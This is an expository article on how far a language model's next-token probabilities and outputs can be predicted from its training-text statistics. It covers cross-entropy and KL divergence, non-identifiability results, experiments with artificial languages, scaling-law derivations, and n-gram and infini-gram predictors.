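# Predicting what language models say from their training text, and the probability of a single output

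## What a language model computes and what its training statistics are

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are applications that run such a program in a loop. Developers set the program's internal numbers, called parameters, by fitting them to an enormous body of text, so one might expect the model's behaviour to follow from the statistics of that text. If it did, someone could use those statistics to predict what the model would do before running it. Otherwise, the only way to find out is to run the model, and a test of practical size is likely to miss rare outputs.

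### Tokens, contexts and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary, the list of all possible tokens, is finite. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives about 128,000 for a recent family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The context is all the text the model has when it predicts the next token: the user's question, any developer instructions that precede it, and whatever the model has already written in reply.

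For each context the model computes one score, z, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token v | context) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The probabilities add up to one, none of them is exactly zero, and together they are called the next-token distribution. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2024) writes in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that a language model, in the strict sense, is only this function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution. It does nothing until somebody builds a system around it. In a chatbot, an inner loop draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and runs the function again until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's turns and the model's.

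Next-token distributions are enough to fix the probability of a whole text. The rule that links them is the chain rule of probability:

p(w_1, w_2, …, w_T) = p(w_1) × p(w_2 | w_1) × … × p(w_T | w_1, …, w_{T−1})

Take the sentence "Cats sleep." and suppose that it consists of three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Context before it | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
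| Cats | (start of text) | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| sleep | Cats | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| . | Cats sleep | 0.3 | −1.20 |

The product, 0.00003, is the probability that a text drawn from this model begins with that sentence. The chain rule gives this probability without approximation. Multiplying by a fourth factor, the probability of a special end-of-text token, gives the probability that the text also ends there.

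Products of this kind shrink very fast. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and most of them have probabilities too small to work with easily. Researchers therefore use log-probabilities, which they can add instead of multiplying. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The log-probability of "Cats sleep." is −10.41, so dropping the minus sign and dividing by its three tokens gives a loss of 3.47. Some researchers instead report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity. For this sentence it is about 32, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

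Training reduces the loss. The developer's software runs the model on a small random batch of real text, computes the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next batch. Each token that actually came next adds to the total before averaging: 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 6.9 if the model gave it probability 0.001. Over many batches, reducing the loss moves the model's probabilities towards the patterns in the text.

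### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of this process. The DeepSeek models were trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Few developers publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for the institute's models. They first train on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and similar text. Next comes a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token.

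Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3, the model trains first on example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse responses (preference tuning), and finally on its own attempts at tasks, with a reward for good ones (reinforcement learning). Different post-training choices produce different models from the same base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows three lines of post-training from one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning directly. Although the reasoning and conversational models share the same pretraining text, the first writes out long intermediate steps and the second answers briefly.

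The two kinds of model are less distinct than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked-out reasoning in the midtraining data, so even their base model was trained on a fair amount of text in the style of an assistant.

### What "the statistics of the training text" can mean

People who say that a model reproduces the statistics of its training data may have quite different things in mind.

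In the most literal sense, a model's training statistics are counts of word sequences. A run of n consecutive words or tokens is called an n-gram, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) traces the idea of predicting language from n-grams to Claude Shannon's work of 1951. To estimate how likely "sat" is after "the cat", we divide the number of times "the cat sat" occurs in the text by the number of times "the cat" does. Anyone with access to the text can do this. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), word frequency, n-gram probabilities for runs of up to five words and similarity of meaning account for much of what models predict over the course of training, though not all of it, even in the smallest models. But most long sequences have never occurred before,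 and raw counts give every new sequence a probability of zero, so a model that relied on them could never write a new text.

On a second reading, the training statistics are the probabilities of the source from which the text was drawn, called the training distribution. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes pretraining as estimating a distribution from samples. On this view, there is some true probability that "sleep" follows "Cats" in the kind of writing the corpus represents, and the corpus is a large sample of that writing. An ideal model would recover the true probability for every context, including contexts that don't occur in the sample. The training distribution is known only through the sample. Aboulalaâ complains that expositions often write the same letter P for the unknown law of the language, the observed frequencies in the corpus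 and the fitted model, which makes them easy to confuse.

There may also be no single distribution that the text comes from. Wagner and Abend concede that a fixed underlying distribution is probably an oversimplification, because language keeps changing. A corpus is also not a random sample of human writing, because developers partly determine the training distribution. DeepSeek filters out web pages that look machine-generated or follow a template, and Ettinger and colleagues choose the proportions of their sources and repeat the documents they rate highly. The distribution of text also need not match the world the text describes. Wagner and Abend cite a finding by Paik and colleagues (2021) that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

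The third, coarser reading is how common a topic, a task or an answer is in the training text, regardless of the exact wording. For example, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two countries is larger, such as France or Brazil. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but the pretraining text they used mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Early in training, their small models tended to pick the name that appeared more often. This tendency weakened later but didn't quite disappear.

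The readings give different results for the same question. A count of the full sentence may well be zero, and almost any country could follow the last few words before the answer ("the larger country is"). The ideal conditional distribution presumably favours Brazil, since people who write such a sentence mostly get it right, while going by how often each country is mentioned would give France. So "the model follows the statistics of its training text" could mean that it answers Brazil, that it answers France, or nothing definite.

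### What one may want to predict

What the statistics are supposed to predict is similarly vague. It could be the next token in a given context, an output (one exact text, from first token to last), or a behaviour (a kind of output that can be worded in many ways, such as refusing a request or naming France as the answer).

Someone who can predict one of these may still be unable to predict the others. If a model gives its most probable token a probability of 0.9 at every step of a hundred-token reply, an observer who guesses that token each time will be right about nine times in ten. The chance of guessing the whole reply word for word is only 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. But the probable replies might all be refusals in slightly different words, in which case a prediction that the model will refuse would almost certainly be right.

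The probability of a behaviour is a sum. Wagner and Abend write it as the total probability of every output that maps to the event of interest:

p(behaviour | context) = Σ p(output | context), over all outputs that count as the behaviour

For the prompt "Paris is the capital of", the relevant sum covers every continuation that amounts to "France", however phrased. Someone has to decide which outputs count as the same behaviour. Wagner and Abend discuss a question about a man's date of birth with two answers, one a bare date and the other the same date with "I think" and "I'm not sure" added. A researcher who studies accuracy would count these as one behaviour, but one who studies how models express doubt would count them as two.

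### Shanahan's claim

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) contains the best-known statement of the view that training statistics explain outputs. Shanahan imagines giving a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and getting "Neil Armstrong" back. He argues that the user has, in an important sense, asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public corpus of English text, rather than who walked on the Moon. He treats "Twinkle twinkle" and a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring in the same way. The answers are a fact about the world, a line from a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the model computes the same kind of thing for all three.

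Shanahan was mainly warning against careless talk of what models "know" or "believe", and his 2024 note rejects the reading on which a model is *just* a next-token predictor in some deep metaphysical sense. The claim can still stand on its own as a prediction about behaviour, but its wording matters. In one place Shanahan has the user ask what is likely "according to your model of the statistics of human language". A base model cannot get that wrong, because whatever distribution it computes is its model of the statistics. In the Moon example, the user asks about the distribution in the public corpus. A model can get this question wrong, and only this version of the claim would let anyone predict what a model says from its training text.

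His claim is fairly clearly about the ideal conditional distribution. He denies that models cut and paste fragments of their training text, and he gives an example that counts of word sequences could hardly explain. After "brink, brank -> brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy -> spluffy", the most likely continuation of "crick, crack ->" is "cruck", because a series of examples in human writing tends to go on as it began. Nobody can inspect the ideal distribution, so the claim is hard to refute with a single strange output. A defender can always reply that the true distribution must have favoured that output. Researchers therefore have to use things they can measure, such as n-gram counts and the frequency of topics and answers, and see how much these explain.

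They also have to do so at each step between the text and the output, because the link can weaken at any of them. A fitted model may differ from the distribution it estimates. Aboulalaâ points out that the training criterion pulls the model towards the corpus, which doesn't guarantee closeness to the true distribution behind the corpus. Post-training then changes the model again. Shanahan holds that his point survives this, and describes the result as a model of human language that has been "slightly skewed". The question becomes which words are most likely to follow, among those that users and paid raters would approve of. But approval is not a statistic of the public corpus, and whether the skew is slight has to be measured. Finally, his question is about the most likely words, whereas a chatbot usually draws its tokens at random from the distribution, under sampling settings that its operator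 chooses, so even someone who knew every probability exactly would often be unable to predict the reply.

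## What the training objective settles and what it leaves open

Pretraining lowers the loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training distribution. If training reached that minimum, anyone who knew the training distribution could predict the model's probabilities. The proof is short and also shows which contexts this guarantee doesn't cover.

### Why the loss is lowest at the training distribution

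Take one context. Let q(v) be the probability that token v comes next in the training distribution, and p(v) the probability that the model gives it. Over many occurrences of this context, the average negative log-probability of the next token approaches the cross-entropy, −Σ q(v) ln p(v). Adding and subtracting the same sum splits it in two:

−Σ q(v) ln p(v) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v) + Σ q(v) ln [q(v) / p(v)]

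The first sum on the right is the entropy of the training distribution, which measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is the same for every model because p doesn't appear in it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the training distribution. It can't be negative. Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the sum Σ q(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)] is at most Σ p(v) − Σ q(v), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the sign gives a KL divergence of at least zero, with equality only if p(v) = q(v) for every token. So the lowest possible loss is the entropy, and a model reaches it only by matching the training distribution.

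Suppose that "sleep" follows "Cats" three quarters of the time and "purr" follows it otherwise:

| Model's probabilities (sleep / purr) | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 1.16 | 0.60 |

The model that almost always predicts the more likely word has the highest loss of the four. To achieve a low loss, a model must assign each word an accurate probability, not just identify which word is more likely.

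A corpus contains many contexts, and the overall loss is an average over them:

expected loss = Σ q(c) × [entropy in context c + KL divergence in context c]

Here q(c) is the share of positions in the text that have context c before them. A context that never occurs has a share of zero, so the model's predictions after it don't affect the loss.

The training program has only the corpus, so the model with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce the corpus's own frequencies. It would assign a probability of one to the continuation of every passage that occurs once. Developers guard against this by also measuring the loss on text they kept out of training.

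### Most contexts never occur

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^5, or about 3 × 10^23, sequences of five tokens. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has at most 1.5 × 10^13 positions where such a sequence can start, so it contains at most one in twenty billion of the possible sequences. Chatbot contexts are often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and almost none of them appear word for word in the corpus.

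Most of the sequences missing from the training text are gibberish, but some are plausible sentences, so their absence matters. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, give the example of a sentence about a park pond full of Diet Coke. Probably nobody had written that sentence before, or a certain jumble of half-words, but the sentence about the pond is clearly likelier in English. A good model has to give the two very different probabilities without having seen either. LeBrun and colleagues expect that new sentences would keep turning up even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text now available for training.

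More data helps only slowly. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) applies a classic result about items whose probabilities follow a power law, where the item of rank r has probability proportional to r^−α. In a sample of m items, the share of probability belonging to items seen exactly once shrinks roughly like m^(1/α − 1). With α = 1.1, ten times the data reduces that share by only about a fifth. The result concerns single items such as words, but the paper extends it to language by assuming that the concepts in text have a similarly long tail. A larger corpus would then always bring new phenomena that occur only once.

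A model computes a next-token distribution even for contexts that weren't in its training text. It uses the same parameters for every context, and contexts that it processes similarly get similar predictions. But the loss doesn't determine which contexts the model processes similarly. That depends on the model's architecture, on the training procedure and partly on chance. Researchers call a model's tendencies to treat certain contexts as similar inductive biases.

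### An average hides rare errors

Even a context that does occur in the training text may have only a tiny influence on the loss. Suppose a context occurs once in a billion positions, and the model's probability for the next token there is too low by a factor of about 22,000, an error of 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). This error adds only 10 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10^-8 nats to the average loss. A test on ten million tokens of fresh text would have about a 1% chance of containing the context. The loss also weights contexts by how often they occur in the training text, not by how often they come up in use, so it gives little weight to a question that is very rare in the corpus, even if thousands of people ask a chatbot that question.

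How much an error adds to the loss also depends on whether the model's probability is too low or too high. If a token really comes next one time in a hundred and the model gives it a probability of one in a million, each occurrence adds about 9 extra nats. If the model instead spreads a total probability of 0.001 over tokens that never come next, the loss rises by only 0.001 nats per position. Even so, a program that draws a thousand tokens from such a model has a 63% chance of drawing at least one that never comes next in real text.

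### Different models with the same loss

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a general argument from these gaps in *Position*. They call language models non-identifiable, meaning that even with unlimited data, the loss doesn't single out one model, and models with equal loss can behave quite differently.

Their main example is a toy language made up of all strings, such as "aaabbb", that obey two rules: the number of a's equals the number of b's, and no a comes after a b. Suppose a model is given the prompt "abaa". No string in the language begins this way, so the prompt has a probability of zero. The true probability of a continuation is the probability of the whole string divided by that of the prompt. Here that is zero divided by zero, so there is no true answer for the model to match. The model still continues the prompt. It might add "bb", which makes the numbers equal, although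 the string still has an a after a b.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small five-layer transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and tested it on eight-symbol prompts that break the order rule. They also trained two comparison models on additional examples of such prompts. The completions in these examples made the numbers equal for one model and unequal for the other.

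| Training | Loss on strings of the language | Order-breaking prompts completed with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra unequal completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra equal completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The losses are nearly identical, and the third column could not have been predicted from the second. The comparison models had special training, so on their own they may be evidence only that such models exist. But the figure also varied among ordinary models, from 34% to 63% over 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point.

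Another objection is that almost no string in real language has a probability of exactly zero, since people can type anything on a web page. Reizinger and colleagues answer with a proof about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, as in Shanahan's "crick, crack -> cruck". They start from a kind of artificial text for which earlier researchers had proved that an ideal predictor learns in context if the prompt contains enough examples. They then define a second distribution that differs only after prompts made up of n examples and a question. After those prompts, it shifts just enough probability from the best answer to the runner-up to make the runner-up more likely. Such prompts become exponentially rarer as n grows, so the KL divergence between the two distributions can be made arbitrarily small. A model can therefore be arbitrarily close to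 the true distribution and still rank the wrong answer first after every such prompt.

This shows only that such a model is possible. The second distribution is contrived, and the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce it. Reizinger and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that inductive biases must help explain why real models learn in context, since a low loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

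Models with identical probabilities in every context may still have different parameters, and further training changes parameters. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023), models with the same pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after further training on a task.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) shows that architecture alone can make a large difference, without any special training data. One of its six toy languages contains strings that start with b and have an even number of a's. A transformer, an LSTM (an older design that reads text one token at a time) and Mamba (a newer alternative to the transformer) reached almost the same loss on this language (0.277, 0.276 and 0.274). On prompts that wrongly started with a, the LSTM's completions had an even number of a's 86% of the time, Mamba's 59% and the transformer's 45%, where chance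 is 50%. The gap was just as wide on correct prompts. The transformer's results varied so much across its five runs that its average means little. The paper also reports each model's lowest loss and highest accuracy, which may come from different points in training. The LSTM isn't better in general, since the transformer did best on more complex languages, such as nested brackets.

One measure of how much ordinary pretraining on real text leaves open is the KL divergence between models that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured this in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. The models quickly became more alike, then drew apart. Later they slowly became more alike again, faster in the larger models and not at all in the smaller ones. The models agreed more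 on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words, as one would expect if the loss constrains a model mainly where the text is plentiful.

*PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and reports highly consistent training across seeds, apart from a few outlier runs. This is compatible with the previous result because *PolyPythias* examines task performance, internal representations and the phases of training, all of which can be stable even when the probabilities of individual rare words vary between seeds.

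### Tests against known probabilities

Nobody can inspect the true distribution of English, so researchers who want to measure a model's error use artificial data from a distribution they define themselves. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) warns that such data is often trivial compared with natural language, with few words and rules.

LeBrun and colleagues made a fairly realistic language by using one model as the source of training text for others. They trained a medium-sized version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model design, from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text. They then defined a sentence's true probability as the probability this model assigns to it. That probability is about 3 in 100 million for "so what's going to happen?" and about 1 in 10^18 for a longer sentence about fisheries and a financial crisis. Next they trained new GPT-2 models of different sizes, and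 an LSTM with about 110 million parameters (roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2), on a million sentences drawn from the source model. They compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. After about five passes through the training data, the medium-sized model gave almost exactly the right probabilities to its training sentences, rare or common, but the error remained on fresh sentences. The researchers then trained models on 30 million sentences instead of one million. The error fell at first and then levelled off.

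To find out where the missing probability had gone, they damaged the test sentences by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens at random, up to 30 times per sentence. The models gave the damaged sentences too much probability. This error adds little to the training loss, because damaged sentences hardly ever occur in the text.

Some shortfall is mathematically necessary because the average shortfall in log-probability, over sentences drawn from the true source, is the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect model. The shortfall grows with rarity, probably partly because rare sentences tend to be long and errors add up over their tokens. The more informative findings are that thirty times the data didn't remove the error and that the model gave badly formed sentences too much probability.

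These models are small by current standards, and 30 million sentences is very little text compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a recent model, so the error would probably be a different size in a recent model. LeBrun and colleagues also suspect that their artificial language has less structure than a natural one. On the other hand, they gave the GPT-2 models an easy task, since a network of the same design had produced the language.

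One possible cause is the optimiser, the rule that decides how far to adjust each parameter. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) reports a similar bias in a much simpler language of 2,048 tokens, where each token depends only on the one before it, and attributes the bias to the optimiser. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each adjustment according to how strongly that parameter has recently affected the loss. For tokens rarer than about 1 in 5,000, a small model trained with Adam assigned probabilities that were, on a geometric average, only a fifteenth of the actual frequencies, and one trained with the variant AdamW assigned about a tenth. Plain gradient descent, which does no such scaling, ended closest to the true distribution, though the paper doesn't establish how much of its advantage comes from rare tokens. All the optimisers minimised the same loss, so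 the bias can't come from the objective. LeBrun and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models with Adam, so the same bias may have contributed to their result.

The structure of the true distribution also matters. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) generated languages in which the next symbol depends only on the previous n − 1 symbols. In some languages, each context had arbitrary probabilities set independently of the others. In others, the probabilities came from a shared set of parameters, so similar contexts had similar continuations. They trained transformers of various depths on 50,000 strings from each language and compared them with classical methods that count sequences and adjust the counts to allow for unseen ones. The table gives the KL divergence from the true language over whole strings (lower is better).

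| Language | Probabilities | Counting | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 6, 8 symbols | arbitrary | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols | arbitrary | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| n = 6, 16 symbols | shared | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| n = 12, 256 symbols | shared | 89.9 | 34.0 |

When the probabilities were arbitrary, counting easily outperformed the transformer. With 16 symbols and n = 6 there are about a million contexts, and what a model learns about one of them is useless for the rest. With shared parameters, the transformer did nearly as well as counting, and in larger languages it did much better, because most contexts there are new and counts are of little use. Natural language presumably contains both kinds of regularity. Grammar learned from one sentence applies to others, but knowing one person's date of birth doesn't help predict another's.

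The weakness seems to be in storing arbitrary probabilities, since transformers can estimate them well from a text in front of them. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) trained transformers on sequences from random chains of this type and found KL divergences close to those of the best possible estimator. The models made their estimates by looking for earlier places in the sequence that partly matched the most recent tokens. But *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive* (2025), which also compared models with an ideal predictor, on a family of about 12,000 artificial sources, found the largest errors early in a sequence, when many sources could still have produced it. And in *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a small transformer handled part of a known grammar equally well after short and long beginnings, but not after deeply nested ones. Deep nesting is rare in that language,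 so these failures add little to the loss.

In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?* (AAAI 2026), Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues found a bias that is easier to trace. Their language consists of the numbers from zero to two million, written in English words. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 6.3 million parameters on a sample of a tenth of the numbers and compared its probabilities with the true ones. When all numbers were equally likely, the KL divergence fell from 0.228 to 0.004 over training. The model also did well when a number's probability rose and fell in cycles of ten (0.427 to 0.007), because the last word of the number gives its place in the cycle. With cycles of three, the model did not learn the pattern. It assigned roughly equal probabilities instead, and the divergence rose slightly, from 0.688 to 0.732. To do better, it would have had to compute remainders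 on division by three, which no single word reveals.

The model was biased toward short numbers that occur inside longer ones. In the language where all numbers are equally likely, it gave "one", "two", "ten", "twenty" and similar numbers much more than their share, and "one" most of all. Just over 1.1 million of the numbers begin with the word "one", and only the number "one" itself ends there, so the correct probability of stopping after "one" is about 9 in 10 million. If the model made it 1 in 100,000 instead, "one" would come up eleven times as often as it should, but the loss per number would rise by only about four millionths of a nat. That increase is too small to notice, but the error would mislead anyone who used the model's probabilities to judge which numbers are common.

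Ranga and colleagues suggest that models of natural language have a similar bias, which would raise the probability of short texts that are often part of longer ones. They didn't test this, and their model is tiny.

### Predicting the average from the text

The average loss can be quite predictable. For years developers have relied on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, but they had to measure the exponent by training models. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent from two properties of the text.

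The first property is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. They find that the remaining uncertainty after n tokens, above the level that no amount of context can remove, shrinks like n^−γ. The other is how fast the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which is roughly like n^−β. The argument then goes as follows:

1. In a corpus of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of a size around P^−1/2.
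2. A real link between tokens at distance n stands out from this noise only if n^−β is larger than P^−1/2. The greatest usable distance therefore grows like P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its loss depends mainly on the uncertainty that remains there. Inserting the distance from step 2 into n^−γ gives an excess loss that shrinks like P^(−γ/(2β)).

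For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles they were 0.265 and 0.94, which give 0.141. Ten times the data should therefore reduce the excess loss by about 35% on the stories and 28% on Wikipedia. The measured losses of GPT-2-style models trained on each collection, and of models in the style of Meta's LLaMA trained on the stories, fell at close to the predicted rates, with no further parameter to adjust.

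*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) takes a more theoretical approach to scaling laws. It starts from Zipf's law, that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and derives how vocabulary, then entropy, and finally loss change with the amount of text. Cagnetta and colleagues consider this construction too stylised to be very informative about long-range dependencies in real language.

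An average can follow such a law even when its parts are hard to predict, because rare contexts contribute little to it. Reizinger and colleagues' three models would look nearly the same on a plot of loss against data, but they would continue "abaa" differently. The exponent also gives only the rate at which the loss falls, so it doesn't determine a particular model's loss, let alone the text it writes.

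The derivation depends on trained models more than its title suggests. Cagnetta and colleagues couldn't measure γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows too fast, so they estimated it from the losses of models they had trained. They got consistent values from several architectures, including one based on counts of word sequences, which makes it more likely that γ is a property of the text. Their theory also assumes that the network learns quickly within the usable distance, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. In their experiments, that distance was only a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether their reasoning holds for models with trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

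## How well counts of word sequences predict a model's next word

The most direct way to use training text to predict a model's next word, rather than its average loss, is to look up what followed the same words in that text.

### Counting and backing off

An n-gram predictor uses only the last n − 1 words of the context and divides counts, as in the earlier example of "the cat sat":

p(w | last n − 1 words) = count(last n − 1 words, then w) / count(last n − 1 words)

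If the corpus doesn't contain those words in that order, the predictor backs off by dropping the oldest word and trying the shorter context, repeating this until it finds a match. If no context is left, it uses plain word frequencies. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) uses such predictors as simple stand-ins for language models, because anyone can compute and inspect all their probabilities exactly.

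Suppose the whole corpus is "The cat sat on the mat. The dog sat on the rug. The cat slept on the rug." Ignoring capitals and counting full stops, it has 21 tokens. These are the counts for "the bird sat on the":

| Context | Occurrences | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| the bird sat on the | 0 | |
| bird sat on the | 0 | |
| sat on the | 2 | mat 1/2, rug 1/2 |
| on the | 3 | rug 2/3, mat 1/3 |
| the | 6 | cat 1/3, rug 1/3, dog 1/6, mat 1/6 |

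The predictor stops at "sat on the" and gives "mat" and "rug" equal probability. With only the last two words, it would have given "rug" a higher probability. Longer contexts are usually more informative, but they occur less often, so the estimates rest on fewer cases. "Sofa" gets a probability of zero in every row.

Some predictors also back off when the context occurs but the word never follows it. "Cat" never follows "sat on the" or "on the", but it follows "the" a third of the time. A common version, called stupid backoff, multiplies the result by 0.4 for every word it drops from the context, so "cat" scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.05. The scores no longer add up to one, but hardly any are zero, which matters to researchers comparing log-probabilities.

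### The longest match in the corpus

Tables of counts grow so quickly with sequence length that researchers usually stopped at five words. A table of 5-grams for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would need 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a sequence are then next to each other, and finding the first and last gives the count. This takes about 20 milliseconds, however long the sequence is. To predict the next word, *Infini-gram* uses the longest stretch at the end of the context that occurs in the corpus.

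The predictor was tested on documents from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text, using counts from 360 billion other tokens of the same collection. It gave the actual next token more than half of the probability in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram predictor. The median match between the preceding text and the counted text was only six tokens long. When the match was 15 tokens or longer, the predictor was right more than 75% of the time. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often depends on knowing a fact.

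Those figures are for text written by people. Liu and colleagues also ran the test on text written by several models, the largest of which was the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama-2. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document and let it continue. The predictor matched the next token in these continuations about as often as in human text, so it missed roughly half. Part of the mismatch comes from random sampling, since the predictor matched more often when the models always wrote their most probable token.

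Adding these counts to a model's predictions improved the predictions, which would not have happened if the model had fully absorbed the counts. This was true even for GPT-J, a model with about six billion parameters that had been trained on the Pile itself. Mixing its probabilities with those of the longest-match predictor lowered its perplexity on test documents from 6.51 to 5.85. For the largest Llama-2, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 4.20. The counts and the models are often right about different tokens. When Llama-2 gave the actual next token a very low probability, the counts still predicted it more than 20% of the time.

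*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) compared counting methods with transformers on part of TinyStories, giving both the same amount of context, up to about 32 tokens. The counting methods, including infini-gram, fell behind the transformers as the context grew, presumably because few long sequences recur.

### Rules chosen after the fact

Exact matching treats "the tired dog" and "the brown dog" as unrelated, though the same words could follow either. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, used more flexible rules, which keep, drop or marginalise each token of the context. For the context "the tired dog", the choices for "tired" are:

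| Treatment of "tired" | What the rule counts in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Keep | what follows "the tired dog" |
| Drop | what follows "the dog" |
| Marginalise | what follows "the", any one token, "dog" |

With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules of this kind. Each produces its own next-token distribution.

Nguyen measured how close a rule comes to a model with the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

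d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose a model continues "the bird sat on the" with "rug" (probability 0.6), "mat" (0.3) or "sofa" (0.1). Its distance from the rule that keeps "sat on the" is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2, and its distance from the rule that keeps only "on the" is 0.1. The rule with the shorter context is closer to the model's predictions, although a back-off predictor would have used the longer context.

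Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories and a 1.4-billion-parameter one on Wikipedia. For each of about 20,000 tokens of fresh text from each source, he computed the model's next-token distribution, found the rule closest to it, and checked whether the rule and the model had the same top choice. They agreed on 79% of predictions for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia. He measured closeness by the largest difference in any single token's probability. When he used the variational distance instead, agreement was 78% and 65%.

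The agreement depends heavily on how many rules are available:

| Rules, with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Longest context that occurs in the corpus | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken context | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best rule that keeps or drops each token | 71.1% | 58.3% |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or marginalises each token | 78.0% | 65.0% |

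Only the top row, from a back-off predictor, is a forecast, because anyone can apply that predictor without running the model. For the other rows, Nguyen had to see the model's prediction before choosing a rule. He stresses that his rules describe predictions rather than explain them, because there is no way to tell from them in advance which rule will fit. In one of his test stories, the model predicts "play" after "Roxy loved to", and the closest rule matches a full stop, any token and "loved to". Later, after "She", the closest rule matches "loved to climb", any token and "She". Its top prediction is "climb", while the model's is "would". Someone with only the story and the training text would not have known to use either rule.

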